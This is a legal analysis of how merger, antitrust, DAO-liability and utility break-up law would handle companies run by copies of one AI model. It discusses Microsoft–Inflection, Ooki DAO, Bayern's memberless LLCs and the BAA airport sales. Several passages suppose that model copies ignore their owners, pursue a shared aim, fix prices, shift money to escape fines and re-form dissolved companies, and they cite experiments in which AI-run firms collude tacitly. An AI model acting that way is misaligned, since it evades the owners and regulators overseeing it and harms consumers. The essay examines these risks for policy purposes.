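British merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and an enterprise can be just part of a business's activities. In September 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Inflection's team, with its know-how and the licence, met that definition. Microsoft had acquired Inflection's ability to develop chatbots, which mattered more than the deal's legal form. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few British users and was a weak competitor to Microsoft.

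Other European authorities took a similar view of the deal but could not act on it. The European Commission considered it a merger, and seven member states asked the Commission to review it even though it fell below the EU's turnover thresholds. The Court of Justice then held in *Illumina* (2024) that national authorities cannot refer deals they have no power to review themselves, and the states withdrew their requests. Germany's competition authority also classed the deal as a merger, but found that it could not investigate because Inflection had too little business in Germany.

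Large technology companies have continued to make deals of this kind. In July 2025 Google hired the chief executive and key researchers of Windsurf, which made a programming assistant, and licensed its technology for a reported $2.4 billion. Nvidia made a similar deal with the chip designer Groq in December 2025, reportedly for $20 billion. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive.

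### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, supplied most of its computing power and had rights to use its models. The CMA began looking into the partnership in December 2023, soon after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Microsoft had publicly supported him.

British law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence over a company's policy, without the power to dictate it. The next is de facto control, where an investor decides policy in practice without holding a majority. The highest is a controlling interest, which usually means more than half the votes. Reaching any of these levels can count as a merger, and so can moving from a lower level to a higher one.

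The CMA generally presumes that a shareholder with more than 25% of the votes has material influence, because such a shareholder can block special resolutions. It may also examine any stake of 15% or more. For example, the broadcaster BSkyB bought 17.9% of its competitor ITV. The authorities found that the stake gave BSkyB material influence because many other shareholders did not vote, and they ordered it to sell most of its shares.

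In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019. That was too long ago for a merger review, which normally has to begin within four months of a deal becoming public. The CMA could therefore act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. It decided that Microsoft had a high level of influence but did not control OpenAI, which had recently become less dependent on Microsoft for computing power. The CMA therefore could not review the partnership, but it said its decision was not a finding that the partnership was harmless.

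It is rather odd that an investor with strong influence over the best-known company in its field escaped review, while the hiring of a much weaker company's staff did not. Timing partly explains this. If the CMA had examined the 2019 investment promptly, material influence would have been enough to meet the control test. But OpenAI was then a research laboratory with hardly any sales, so the investment might have failed the size tests.

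In 2024, the CMA also found that Google had not acquired material influence over the AI company Anthropic. It did not need to decide whether Amazon had, because Anthropic's British business was too small for a review.

Since January 2025, a new threshold in British law has made it easier for the CMA to review deals involving small targets. It can review a deal if one company has at least 33% of a British market and more than £350 million of British turnover, and the other has some connection with Britain, even if the two companies don't compete. But in March 2025 the government announced that it would consult on making the tests of material influence and market share more predictable, which could narrow the CMA's discretion.

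### What American companies must report

The American rules on reporting deals in advance do not include a test of influence. They depend on what the buyer acquires and what it is worth:

1. If the buyer acquires voting shares in a corporation, it must add up all the voting shares it will hold. It may have to file once their value passes $133.9 million, even if they are a small minority. Shares without votes do not count.
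2. If the buyer acquires an interest in a partnership or limited liability company, it has to file only if it gains the right to at least half of the profits, or half of the assets if the business closes.
3. If the buyer acquires assets, their value counts. An ordinary non-exclusive licence is generally not an acquisition of assets, and neither is hiring people.

A buyer of up to 10% of a company's voting shares is exempt if it is investing passively and does not intend to take part in basic business decisions.

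Under these rules, Microsoft could increase its influence over OpenAI without meeting the filing test, because OpenAI's commercial arm was not then a corporation and Microsoft's reported share of its profits was capped at 49%. In October 2025 OpenAI turned this arm into a corporation, and Microsoft received a stake of about 27%. Later purchases of the corporation's voting shares would fall under the first rule. The Inflection deal used a non-exclusive licence and job offers, and Meta's stake in Scale AI reportedly carried no votes.

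A deal that nobody has to report can still violate Section 7. The FTC reportedly opened an inquiry into the Inflection deal in 2024. In a January 2025 report on AI partnerships, FTC staff noted that large cloud companies had obtained consultation, control and exclusivity rights over AI developers. The FTC can also extend the reporting rules. Since 2013 it has required drug companies to report some exclusive patent licences as asset purchases, even though the original owner keeps the patent.

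### Stakes below every threshold

Suppose the supplier of the model in the forty-company example takes 4% of each company as part of its licence fee. If each company is worth $100 million, each stake is worth $4 million, and the supplier files nothing in the United States. A 4% stake is also well below the level at which the CMA would normally look at a shareholding. If a different, unrelated owner holds the other 96% of each company, the MHHI for the market that twenty of them supply rises only from 500 to about 516.

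Section 7 could still apply, since it has no minimum stake and Kernodle looked at everything the managers held. But a plaintiff would have to show that competition suffered because of the stock. The supplier's influence over prices comes from its model and would be the same without the shares. The plaintiff would have a stronger case if the supplier had used its votes to make companies keep the model or reject a competitor's. That would mainly harm other developers, and it would resemble *du Pont*, in which a supplier used its shares in a customer to sell to that customer.

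The exemption for passive investors is also poorly suited to AI suppliers, because a supplier could promise never to vote its shares or speak to a director, as Vanguard more or less did, while its model still made every decision.

The four sets of rules would treat a licence without any shares differently:

| Rule | What it requires | A licence for a model that makes every decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
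| Section 7 of the Clayton Act | Acquisition of any shares or assets | Probably outside, since the supplier acquires neither |
| US filing rules | Voting shares, assets or half the profits of an unincorporated business | No filing |
| EU Merger Regulation | The possibility of decisive influence, including through a contract | Possible, if a long contract gives the supplier lasting power over management |
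| British merger law | Ability to influence policy materially | Possible, if the supplier can steer the model's decisions |

British law offers the best chance of covering an AI model's influence over a company. The statute refers to a person who can influence a company's policy "directly or indirectly" and does not require that person to hold shares. The CMA's guidance lists consultancy agreements as a possible source of influence, and a model that decides prices, hiring and investment affects policy more than most consultants do.

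The CMA would still have to show that the supplier holds the influence. The supplier looks more like the maker of a useful tool if each owner writes the instructions for its own copy and can switch to another model. If the supplier can change how the copies behave after they are installed, it comes much closer to having material influence. The supplier could then bring the companies under common control one at a time. Each has 5% of the market, so the fifth would bring the group to 25%, the share at which the CMA can usually review a merger. The four-month limit would be less of an obstacle than it was with OpenAI, because it starts only when the important facts are public or the CMA has them.

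Section 8 of the Clayton Act separately forbids the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size. The forty companies each have their own registered directors, and the model is neither a director nor an officer. Twenty competitors could therefore have one model make all their decisions without sharing a director.

### Purchases by companies with no common parent

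American filing rules add together the purchases of all companies under the same ultimate parent. If three subsidiaries of one parent each buy a third of a competitor worth $240 million, the parent has made a $240 million purchase and may have to report it. If three of the forty companies with unrelated owners do the same, each has made an $80 million purchase and none has to file. A rule against devices for avoiding the filing requirement might apply if someone had split the purchase on purpose, but it would be hard to use against owners who had never spoken to one another.

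Regulators have already faced a similar problem with fund managers. When several investment funds share a manager but have no common parent, each fund counts its own shares separately. In 2020 the FTC proposed adding together the holdings of funds under common management but did not adopt the change. The same principle could cover companies that take their decisions from one AI model. The FTC's existing definition of an "associate" includes an entity with the right to manage another's operations or investment decisions. That might include a model's supplier if the licence hands over those decisions completely. At present, the definition affects what information a company must include in a filing and does not combine separate purchases into one.

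Other laws deal more directly with whether buyers act together. American securities law can treat investors who cooperate in buying or voting shares as one group, which must disclose its holdings once they pass 5% of a public company. Law360's *SEC Says Climate-Tied Investor Actions May Pose Legal Risk* describes a Securities and Exchange Commission report on a successful campaign to put environmentally minded directors on ExxonMobil's board. In the report, the commission warned institutional investors and asset managers generally that working together to influence companies could expose them to more scrutiny. British merger law treats people who act together to gain control of a company as one person.

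These rules could help if the copies share an aim and carry out a joint plan to buy competitors. The companies are legal persons and would be acting together in an ordinary sense, even if no human had arranged it. If forty isolated copies each conclude that a competitor is cheap, they are not acting together, even if they all bid for it on the same morning.

### Growth from retained profits

A company can also grow by reinvesting its profits. Suppose one of the twenty companies in separate markets starts with 5% of sales and increases them by 15% a year while its market stays the same size. It will have about 20% of sales after ten years and 40% after fifteen. It may have bought machines, hired staff and opened offices, but it has never bought another company, so regulators have nothing to review under merger law.

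The *Inflection* decision narrows this gap slightly, since a company that takes over a competitor's whole team and technology can no longer assume that British law will treat this as ordinary hiring. The decision would not help against a company that recruits one person at a time from many employers, or that needs few people because its model does most of the work. A competitor's customers can also switch to the company without any deal, which competition law is normally meant to encourage when a company offers them something better.

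## Suing an organisation that nobody manages: the Ooki DAO case

A competition case needs a defendant, and in the third version of the forty-company example no human directs any of the companies. A plaintiff could still sue the companies. Each is a legal person, the Sherman Act's definition of a "person" includes corporations and associations, and American states require registered companies to name an agent who accepts court papers. It is less clear who would answer the claim, who would pay, and who would obey an order. American courts have faced those questions in cases about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which often aren't registered.

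A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, does business through software on a blockchain, a ledger of transactions that many independent computers maintain. The software carries out trades and collects fees automatically. People who hold the DAO's tokens vote on changes to the software and on how to spend the DAO's money. A DAO has no board, and its token holders may know one another only by pseudonyms.

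### From a company to its token holders

From 2019, a company called bZeroX ran trading software on the Ethereum blockchain. Customers put up collateral and bet on the rise or fall of cryptocurrencies. The company held digital keys that let it change the code, pause trading and direct customers' funds. In August 2021 it handed control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, whose token holders controlled the keys. The business carried on as before. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, alleged that the founders made the change because they thought it would protect the business from regulators.

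The CFTC sued the DAO in September 2022. It delivered the court papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Judge William Orrick allowed this, and four groups with cryptocurrency interests objected. According to Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022), when it emerged that the CFTC knew the identities of two token holders, Orrick required it to serve them as well. Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022) reports that he confirmed on 20 December that the CFTC had served the DAO properly. He treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people who join together for a common purpose without a charter.

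The token holders never defended the case. Fortune's *The obscure DAO at the center of a case* (2022) reported that a proposal to pay for a legal defence had drawn two votes soon after polling opened. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* said that anyone who appeared in court might identify themselves as a member and so become personally liable.

Orrick concluded that the DAO had stayed away as a "strategic decision". On 8 June 2023 he gave judgment by default, accepting the CFTC's factual allegations because the DAO had not contested them. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), he held that the DAO was a "person" under the commodities statute and fined it $214,514 for each of three violations, or $643,542 in all. He also banned it permanently from the business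 and ordered it to take down its website, which he thought might be the only way to give the ban any effect. The court's *Judgment* (2023) extends the takedown to any American web host or domain registrar that receives notice of it.

Blockworks' *CFTC Legally Served Ooki DAO via Website Help Bot, Court Rules* reports that the founders had to pay $250,000 in a parallel settlement, but it is unclear whether the CFTC ever collected the DAO's own fine. Cryptonewz (2022) put the DAO's treasury at over $3 million, nearly five times the fine, but much of that was in the DAO's own tokens, which would be hard to sell once a court had ordered the business to close. The judgment did not require any individual member to pay, although the CFTC (2023) noted that its separate order against the founders had found them liable, as members, for debts arising from the DAO's violations.

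The effect of the shutdown is also uncertain. The DAO had already blocked American visitors from its website in October 2022, according to Fortune. Taking down a website does not delete software from a blockchain, and people with enough technical skill can often use such software without the site. The token holders could have used their keys to pause trading, but a web host could not do that.

### Partners behind the software

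A later plaintiff went further in looking for someone to pay. Lido DAO pools its customers' cryptocurrency and puts it up as a deposit for computers that verify Ethereum transactions, keeping part of the reward. Andrew Samuels lost money on about 132 Lido tokens and sued in December 2023, claiming that the DAO had sold unregistered securities. Of its three founders, one lived in Cyprus, another lived in a remote Australian territory, and nobody seemed to know where the third was. A company called Dolphin CL came to court to argue that Lido was only autonomous software and so could not be sued.

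Chhabria (2024), in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, rejected that argument at the pleading stage. The judge thought the alleged conduct was that of "an entity run by people", since Lido had voting token holders, a treasury and more than 70 employees. Under California law, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, even if they don't mean to, and each partner is normally liable for all its debts. Three investment firms that had allegedly helped run Lido therefore had to stay in the case. The judge dismissed a fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint alleged little more than that it had bought tokens.

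The CFTC argued in the Ooki case that people joined the association by voting their tokens, as Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* explains. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* points out that Judge Orrick suggested a wider test, under which merely holding a token might be enough to join.

Neither case was about competition, but the procedural part of *Ooki* applies easily to antitrust suits. Orrick relied on *Go-Video v. Akai* (1989), a Clayton Act case in which the Ninth Circuit asked whether a foreign defendant had enough contact with the United States as a whole. An antitrust plaintiff suing a company run by a model would not have to show that the company had ties to any particular state.

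The rulings on liability are less useful, because both judges found people behind the software. The forty companies are also registered, unlike Ooki DAO. Goldman notes in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* that registering a legal entity would have shielded Lido's investors. Registration makes the forty companies easier to sue than a DAO, but leaves the plaintiff with fewer people to collect from. It also gives the companies more reason to appear in court, since nobody risks personal liability by hiring a lawyer for them.

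A plaintiff might argue that the forty companies are partners in one business, since California allows companies to be partners. Their shared aim would support that argument, but partners must own a business together, and these companies keep separate accounts. The argument would become plausible if they pooled their profits.

### A company without members

The example assumes that a company can operate with no human in charge. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already permits this for a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners are its "members", and a private operating agreement largely determines how it makes decisions. In Bayern (2015), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, the central idea is that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to the output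 of an algorithm. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular software system decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property that the system needs.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving no members.

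The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that courts would not accept the last step. New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", and other states' statutes are written on the assumption that members or managers run the company. Bayern replied that a definition cannot override the statute's working provisions, and that New York's rules on dissolution allow for a period without members.

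Such a period may be short, however. Dilendorf's *Forming and operating a Wyoming DAO LLC* (2021) describes a Wyoming provision for naming a new member within ninety days of the last one leaving. Bayern regards similar limits in other statutes as defaults, which suggests an operating agreement could change them. But a deadline for finding a new member looks more like an emergency rule than permission to operate without members permanently, so Scherer's objection has some force.

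Bayern has two alternatives that do not depend on winning this point. In one, the founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and then withdraws from both, leaving each as the other's only member. In the other, the company has members who cannot interfere. For instance, it might have 1,000 members around the world and require 990 of them to approve any change. If the founder pays 20 of them to vote no every time, at most 980 can vote yes, so no change can pass.

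Only one state would have to accept any of these arrangements, because other states apply the law of the state of registration to a company's internal affairs. In Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern said that new laws in Vermont and Wyoming come close to guaranteeing that the arrangements work.

Ordinary corporations are harder to leave without human managers. Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, and a British company must have at least one human director. But a director can still approve everything a model proposes, so the registered directors of the forty companies could satisfy these rules without making any decisions themselves.

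In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, accepted Bayern's reading of the law and was alarmed by it. He expected companies without human controllers to be most successful at crime, because they have no bodies to imprison and can copy themselves. He also argued that a ban would fail because governments cannot tell who controls the companies they register, companies can easily move to another legal system, and states that compete for registrations have little reason to ask who is in control. His emphasis on crime fits the forty companies poorly, since they might grow rich by selling good products, but his points about secrecy and mobility apply to them whether or not they break the law.

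### Who can see who owns a company

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to reduce secrecy about who owns companies in the United States. It required most small companies to tell the Treasury which individuals owned at least 25% of them or exercised substantial control. Reporting began in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, including those formed in Delaware and Wyoming. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state still had to report, and even they did not have to name American owners. Antitrust agencies can demand ownership records in an investigation, but they must first suspect a violation.

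EU member states must keep registers of the individuals who ultimately own or control companies, usually through a stake of more than 25%. In November 2022 the Court of Justice struck down the rule that had opened these registers to everyone, though public authorities and people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering, can still use them. Britain's register remains open to the public, and in November 2025 the government began phasing in identity checks on directors and owners.

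A European investigator would therefore have a better chance of discovering that one person owned all forty companies. The registers would help much less with the other two versions. With forty unrelated owners, a search would correctly produce forty unrelated names. If a company has no individual owner or controller, EU rules put its senior managers on the register instead, so a figurehead might appear there with no sign that a model made the decisions. None of these registers records what software runs a company. An investigator would learn much more from the developer's customer list or a cloud provider's bills.

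### Which sanctions still work

Fines raise two problems, and the first is legal. The Justice Department can obtain a fine under the Sherman Act only through a criminal prosecution. The usual maximum for a company is $100 million, though it can be higher if the gains or losses were large. Courts normally attribute criminal intent to a company through the people who acted for it, and there may be no such people here. The European Commission can impose fines more easily, because it can fine a company for negligence without a criminal trial. Private plaintiffs in the United States can claim treble damages without proving criminal intent.

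The second problem is whether a fine would change anything. LoPucki called such companies "impossible to punish", but a fine can work without frightening anyone if it takes away resources that the model needs. Arbel (2026) applies this idea in a proposal for companies that humans own and AI systems run. The systems would need the companies' property to pursue their goals, so they would respond rationally to the threat of liability. In the experiments with competing models, only heavy fines made much difference.

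Limited liability further weakens the threat of a fine. Suppose one company gains $10 million by fixing prices, spends $8 million of it on services from the other thirty-nine, and has $2 million left when the court rules. It cannot pay more than $2 million, however large the fine. If it had an even chance of getting caught, the expected cost was $1 million against a gain of $10 million. Creditors can sometimes recover money that a company gave away to avoid paying them, but they usually can't recover a fair price paid for a real service.

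Private antitrust law offers a partial answer. American courts hold each member of a price-fixing conspiracy liable for all the trebled damages, so a plaintiff who proved an agreement among the twenty companies in one market could collect from whichever had money. In the EU, the Commission could reach the other companies' money if it showed that they all formed one undertaking.

**Injunctions** may work better on a model than on a human manager in one respect, because a court could order specific changes to the model's instructions and an inspector could test whether the prices changed. But if the company ignored the order, the court would have no manager to jail for contempt. It would have to rely on the company's suppliers, as Orrick relied on web hosts. Banks, cloud providers and the model's developer could all stop a company from trading.

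An American injunction normally binds only the defendant, its agents and those who knowingly help it disobey. Orrick addressed his takedown order to web hosts that had not taken part in the case, and Ooki DAO did not appear to object on its own behalf, so a contested case might go differently. A company could also do without a cloud provider or a developer by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers, though it would still need a bank or some other way to take customers' money.

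**Dissolution** ends the company but not the model. A new LLC costs a few hundred dollars at most, and the same model could be running it within days. The effect depends on what the new company has to replace. It would be large if the old company owned a refinery that a court sold to an independent buyer, and small if it owned little besides a website and some customer contracts.

American courts sometimes make a new company pay an old one's debts if it is merely a continuation of the old one. They usually look for the same owners and directors, which is hard to do when neither company has any members. Under European law, the continuity of the business itself matters more. In *Skanska* (2019), the Court of Justice held that companies that had taken over the businesses of dissolved cartel members could be liable for the damage the cartel had caused. Orrick reasoned somewhat similarly about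 Ooki, treating the switch from a company to a DAO as a sign that the violations would continue and citing it as a reason for a permanent ban. A court could try to write an order covering any successor run by the same model, but someone would have to identify those companies.

Prison is the sanction that most obviously depends on a human. An individual who breaks the Sherman Act can be imprisoned for up to ten years. Under the Clayton Act, a company's crime is also the crime of any director, officer or agent who authorised, ordered or carried out the unlawful acts. A registered director who never looks at prices has probably done none of these. Someone who set up the companies in order to fix prices could be guilty, but there might be no such person if the model had formed them through companies it already ran.

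Britain has a milder sanction that suits figureheads better. If a company broke competition law and a director's conduct makes them unfit, a court can ban the director from running companies for up to fifteen years. It can take into account that the director ought to have known about the breach. A British company needs a human director, so the threat of a ban may make people less willing to act as figureheads, although the ban would not affect the model directly.

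## Break-ups without proof of wrongdoing: US utilities and British airports

Fines, injunctions and bans on directors require that somebody has broken the law, but some statutes let the authorities break up companies that have done nothing illegal. The US Congress passed one for electricity and gas companies in 1935, and in 2009 Britain's Competition Commission used another to make the airport operator BAA sell three airports. Neither statute required the authorities to prove an agreement, an abuse or a merger.

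### How a small investment controlled many utilities

In the 1920s, American financiers bought up local electricity and gas companies through holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. They then set up more holding companies to own the first ones. Samuel Insull built one of the largest of these pyramids from Chicago. It collapsed in 1932 and wiped out many small investors' savings.

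A pyramid gives an investor control of far more capital than the investor has put in. Suppose a group of operating companies has $256 million of capital, half from voting shares and half from bonds and other securities without votes. If 50% of the votes is enough for control, a holding company can control them all with $64 million. If it raises that $64 million in the same way, a second holding company can control it with $16 million, and so on:

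| Layer | Total capital | Voting shares | Cost of half the votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating companies | $256 million | $128 million | $64 million |
| First holding company | $64 million | $32 million | $16 million |
| Second holding company | $16 million | $8 million | $4 million |
| Third holding company | $4 million | $2 million | $1 million |

The investor at the top controls $256 million of capital with $1 million. Even if every company had only voting shares, control would cost $16 million, a sixteenth of the capital.

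Such an investor may care more about fees than about the operating companies' profits. If the investor holds only voting shares, it has a claim on a sixteenth of those profits. An extra dollar of management fees costs it about 6 cents in lost profits, but brings in a whole dollar if it owns the firm that charges the fee. In the 1935 act, Congress complained of excessive charges for services and of control "exerted through disproportionately small investment". The supplier of an AI model that runs forty companies for a licence fee has invested nothing in them.

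### What the 1935 act ordered

The Public Utility Holding Company Act required holding companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company with 10% of a utility's votes counted as a holding company unless it could show that it had no control. A person with a "controlling influence over the management or policies" of a utility could also count as one, even without owning shares, if the SEC decided after a hearing that the public interest, or the protection of investors or consumers, required it (House Committee on Financial Services, *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*, 2004).

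Section 11 told the SEC to reorganise the industry:

1. Each holding company could keep one "integrated" system, meaning plants and lines that were or could be physically connected and that made economic sense to run together in one area or region. It could also keep businesses incidental to that system.
2. It could keep additional systems only if they would lose substantial economies on their own, lay in the same state or adjoining ones, and did not make the group too large for local management and effective regulation.
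3. It had to remove surplus layers. As an SEC speech of 1940 explained, an operating company could have at most a "grandfather". The third holding company in the table would have had to go.
4. It had one year to comply with an order, or two if the SEC gave it more time. A court could take possession of a company that failed to comply and appoint a trustee to dispose of its assets.

The SEC did not have to show that anyone had paid too much for electricity. The act also dealt directly with political influence by forbidding registered holding companies to give money to candidates or parties and requiring their lobbyists to report what they earned.

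Section 13 regulated service contracts. It generally required companies in the same group to serve one another at cost, and it let the SEC set rules for independent firms whose main business was serving utilities. Section 13 is a closer precedent for regulating an AI supplier than anything in merger law, because it applied to outside contractors that held no shares in their customers.

Utilities called Section 11 the "death sentence". According to a 1938 SEC speech, they attacked the limit of one system per company but hardly objected to the removal of layers. Time reported that the government first went to court over a harmless clause and that the SEC was slow to ask companies for their plans.

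The Supreme Court upheld the registration rules in 1938 and Section 11 in two cases in 1946. In one, *North American Co. v. SEC*, the holding company argued that owning shares was not interstate commerce, and that a forced sale would deprive its shareholders of property. The Court answered that the company used its shares to take part in an interstate business, and that its shareholders would receive either the shares it gave up or their fair value. It added that domination can come from "subtle or unexercised power", so the SEC did not have to show that a holding company had given orders.

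By 1950, holding companies had divested more than 750 companies, often by distributing the shares to their own shareholders, as Standard Oil had done. The number of registered holding-company systems fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958.

### Why Congress repealed it

The act came to look like an obstacle to investment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* explains that the act's restrictions had in effect limited ownership of utilities to a small set of specialised companies. When Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway bought into the utility MidAmerican in 2000, it took about three-quarters of the equity but just under 10% of the votes, to avoid becoming a holding company under the act.

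The requirement that a system be connected and confined to one region also held up mergers. Melnyk and Lamb (2006), in *PUHCA's Gone*, cite a 2002 ruling that sent the merger of American Electric Power and Central and South West back to the SEC because the SEC had not adequately explained how the combination met that requirement. Supporters of repeal argued that other regulators of electricity prices and company accounts now provided most of the oversight the act was meant to provide. Congress repealed the act in 2005, effective early 2006, but kept regulators' right to inspect holding companies' books.

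### British market investigations and BAA

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, British authorities can investigate a whole market to determine whether any feature of it prevents, restricts or distorts competition, which the act calls an "adverse effect on competition". A feature can be the market's structure or the conduct of sellers or customers, even if that conduct is lawful. The Competition Appeal Tribunal (2012) explained that an authority which finds such an effect must decide whether action is needed and, if so, take it.

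The British government privatised BAA in 1987 as a single company. The CMA's *Evaluation of BAA market investigation remedies* reports that BAA served 62% of British air passengers at its seven airports and controlled 81% of London's runway capacity. The Competition Commission, a predecessor of the CMA, found that the airports did not compete with each other and that common ownership was itself one of the causes. In March 2009 it ordered BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and either Edinburgh or Glasgow within two years. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Provisional decision on remedies in BAA airports market investigation*, the Commission thought that neither regulation nor rules on BAA's conduct would create the rivalry that separate owners would.

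BAA sold Gatwick in December 2009 but challenged the order. The Competition Appeal Tribunal quashed the findings on common ownership the same month for apparent bias, because a member of the investigating panel had advised a pension fund with links to a possible buyer. The Court of Appeal restored the findings in October 2010. BAA then argued that circumstances had changed, and lost again. It sold Edinburgh in 2012 and Stansted in 2013, almost six years after the investigation began.

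The CMA's 2016 evaluation found that passengers and airlines had benefited. This finding is encouraging but not conclusive, because the CMA was judging its predecessor's work and air travel was recovering from a recession at the time. Oxera's *Evaluation of the Competition Commission's BAA airports market investigation* (2018) defends the break-up in more detail, but Gatwick had hired the consultancy.

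The same power can deal with tacit coordination. In 2014 the Competition Commission concluded that conditions in the British cement market allowed the three largest producers to coordinate. Without proving an agreement, it ordered one of them to sell a cement plant and restricted the letters in which producers announced price rises.

In January 2026 the British government proposed replacing the two-stage process, a market study followed by an investigation, with a single review. The CMA's *Update on our approach to market interventions* (2026) did not dispute the aim and accepted that up to three years was too long in nearly all cases. Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime* explains that the legal test would become an "adverse effect on consumers". This would bring the British power closer to American antitrust law and make it less useful against companies that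 grow powerful while treating their customers well. However, Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports that the CMA would gain the power to investigate algorithms in all contexts and to make companies run tests on them.

### Germany's power and the price reporters

Since 2023 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, has had a similar power under Section 32f of the competition act. After an inquiry into a sector, it can order remedies for a "significant and continuing malfunctioning of competition" without proving that anyone broke the law. The remedies range from giving rivals access to data to separating business units. The Bundeskartellamt's *Sector inquiries and remedies* notes that the authority can order a company to sell part of its business only if the company is dominant or a large digital firm.

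At first the authority could impose remedies only on companies that had contributed significantly to the problem, and only where ordinary competition law seemed inadequate. It also had to issue a formal finding before ordering a remedy. Parliament dropped all three conditions in a package against high fuel prices that took effect on 1 April 2026. In *Tackling High Fuel Prices*, Rengier and Preetz (2026) point out that the wording now seems to cover companies that merely operate in a market with weak competition, although constitutional and EU law will probably limit this. Both had advised an oil company on the legislation.

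The first case under Section 32f resembles a case against the supplier of a shared model. In March 2025 the authority began examining two services, Argus Media and S&P Global, that give fuel wholesalers detailed, current information on one another's prices. It had no evidence of a specific infringement, but thought the services might weaken competition. Both challenged its demands for information.

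In April 2026 a court in Düsseldorf suspended the authority's demands for information. SZA's *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that the court doubted whether the authority could compel answers at all in such a case. The court also thought the services should not have to remedy weak competition in fuel, since they do not trade in it. It extended its reasoning to the new version of the law. The authority said in *Gericht stoppt Untersuchung des Kraftstoffgroßhandels* (2026) that it had appealed and could not continue the case without the information.

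An AI supplier could use the same defence, because it does not sell what its customers sell. If the Federal Court of Justice agrees with the Düsseldorf court, the German power might apply to twenty companies that use one model but not to the firm that supplies it. The supplier's case would be weaker in one respect, because the Düsseldorf court also relied on the right of the press to protect its sources.

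### Objections to breaking up lawful companies

A company can avoid a price-fixing case by not fixing prices, but it cannot know whether an authority will object to the structure of its market. In a joint statement published by DIHK, German business associations call for Section 32f to be abolished and say that it discourages firms from entering markets. Paul, Weiss' *UK CMA updates and consolidates guidance on its wide-reaching markets regime* says that the opening of a British investigation is thought to reduce the value of the companies concerned.

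Defenders can answer that these orders are not punishments. BAA paid no fine and received about £3.8 billion for its three airports. In a ZDF interview quoted by auto motor und sport's *Spritpreis-Untersuchung*, Tomaso Duso, who chairs Germany's Monopolies Commission, said that Section 32f was right in principle and that the law set high hurdles for using it, though parliament lowered those hurdles shortly afterwards.

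Break-ups may also lose economies of scale. The 1935 act made an exception for systems that would lose substantial economies if separated, but Congress still came to think the act too restrictive. This objection is weaker for companies whose efficiency comes from a licensed AI model, because each can keep its licence after a sale. It becomes much stronger if the order also forbids them to use the best model available.

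Break-up powers could also be misused for political ends. Germany passed its 2026 amendments within two weeks, during a surge in fuel prices. The British proposals would replace the independent panels that decide market investigations with the CMA's board or its committees, and A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda* objects that this removes an important check. Appeals to the courts offer some protection, as BAA's first challenge showed, but they were also the main reason the airport sales took so long. Such delays are a serious weakness against companies that a model can reorganise in days.

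### Which of the forty companies these laws could break up

If one person owned all forty companies, the British power would work well against the twenty that share a market, since common ownership prevents competition between them, as it did between BAA's airports. The CMA would struggle to use the power against the other twenty, because it would have to find a market where their common owner reduces competition.

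A law modelled on the 1935 act would have roughly the opposite effect. It could force the owner to give up companies in unrelated businesses, whether bought or founded, without evidence of harm to consumers. But it might let the owner keep all twenty companies in the shared market as one integrated system. The 1935 act could allow local monopolies because state regulators controlled electricity prices, but most industries have no such regulator.

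Congress would also need a new way to define which businesses belong together under one owner. Utilities can be judged by whether power lines connect them or could connect them, but there is no comparable test for a hotel and a software company.

If forty unrelated people own the companies, there is no common owner to break up. The 1935 act's phrase "controlling influence" could still have covered a supplier that kept the power to change the model's decisions. In Britain, the CMA could treat the twenty companies' reliance on one model as a feature of their market and restrict how they use it, if it had evidence that the model kept prices high.

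### A new owner with the same model

A forced sale works by changing whose profits a company pursues. When BAA owned both Heathrow and Gatwick, it gained little if one airport took passengers from the other. Gatwick's new owner kept the whole profit from each passenger it won, so the airport's managers had a reason to compete.

That reasoning fails if the copies of a model pursue a shared aim and ignore their owners' interests. If an authority sold all forty companies to forty honest strangers who left the copies in charge, the dividends would go to different people, but prices, hiring and investment would stay the same.

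If each copy does follow its new owner's instructions, the sale has some effect, but perhaps a small one. In Lee's pricing experiment, four separate firms that all ran Claude earned 79% of the extra profit available to a single owner of all four. Breaking up a monopolist in that market would therefore have removed only about a fifth of the extra profit if every buyer had kept Claude, compared with about three-quarters if they had all used DeepSeek.

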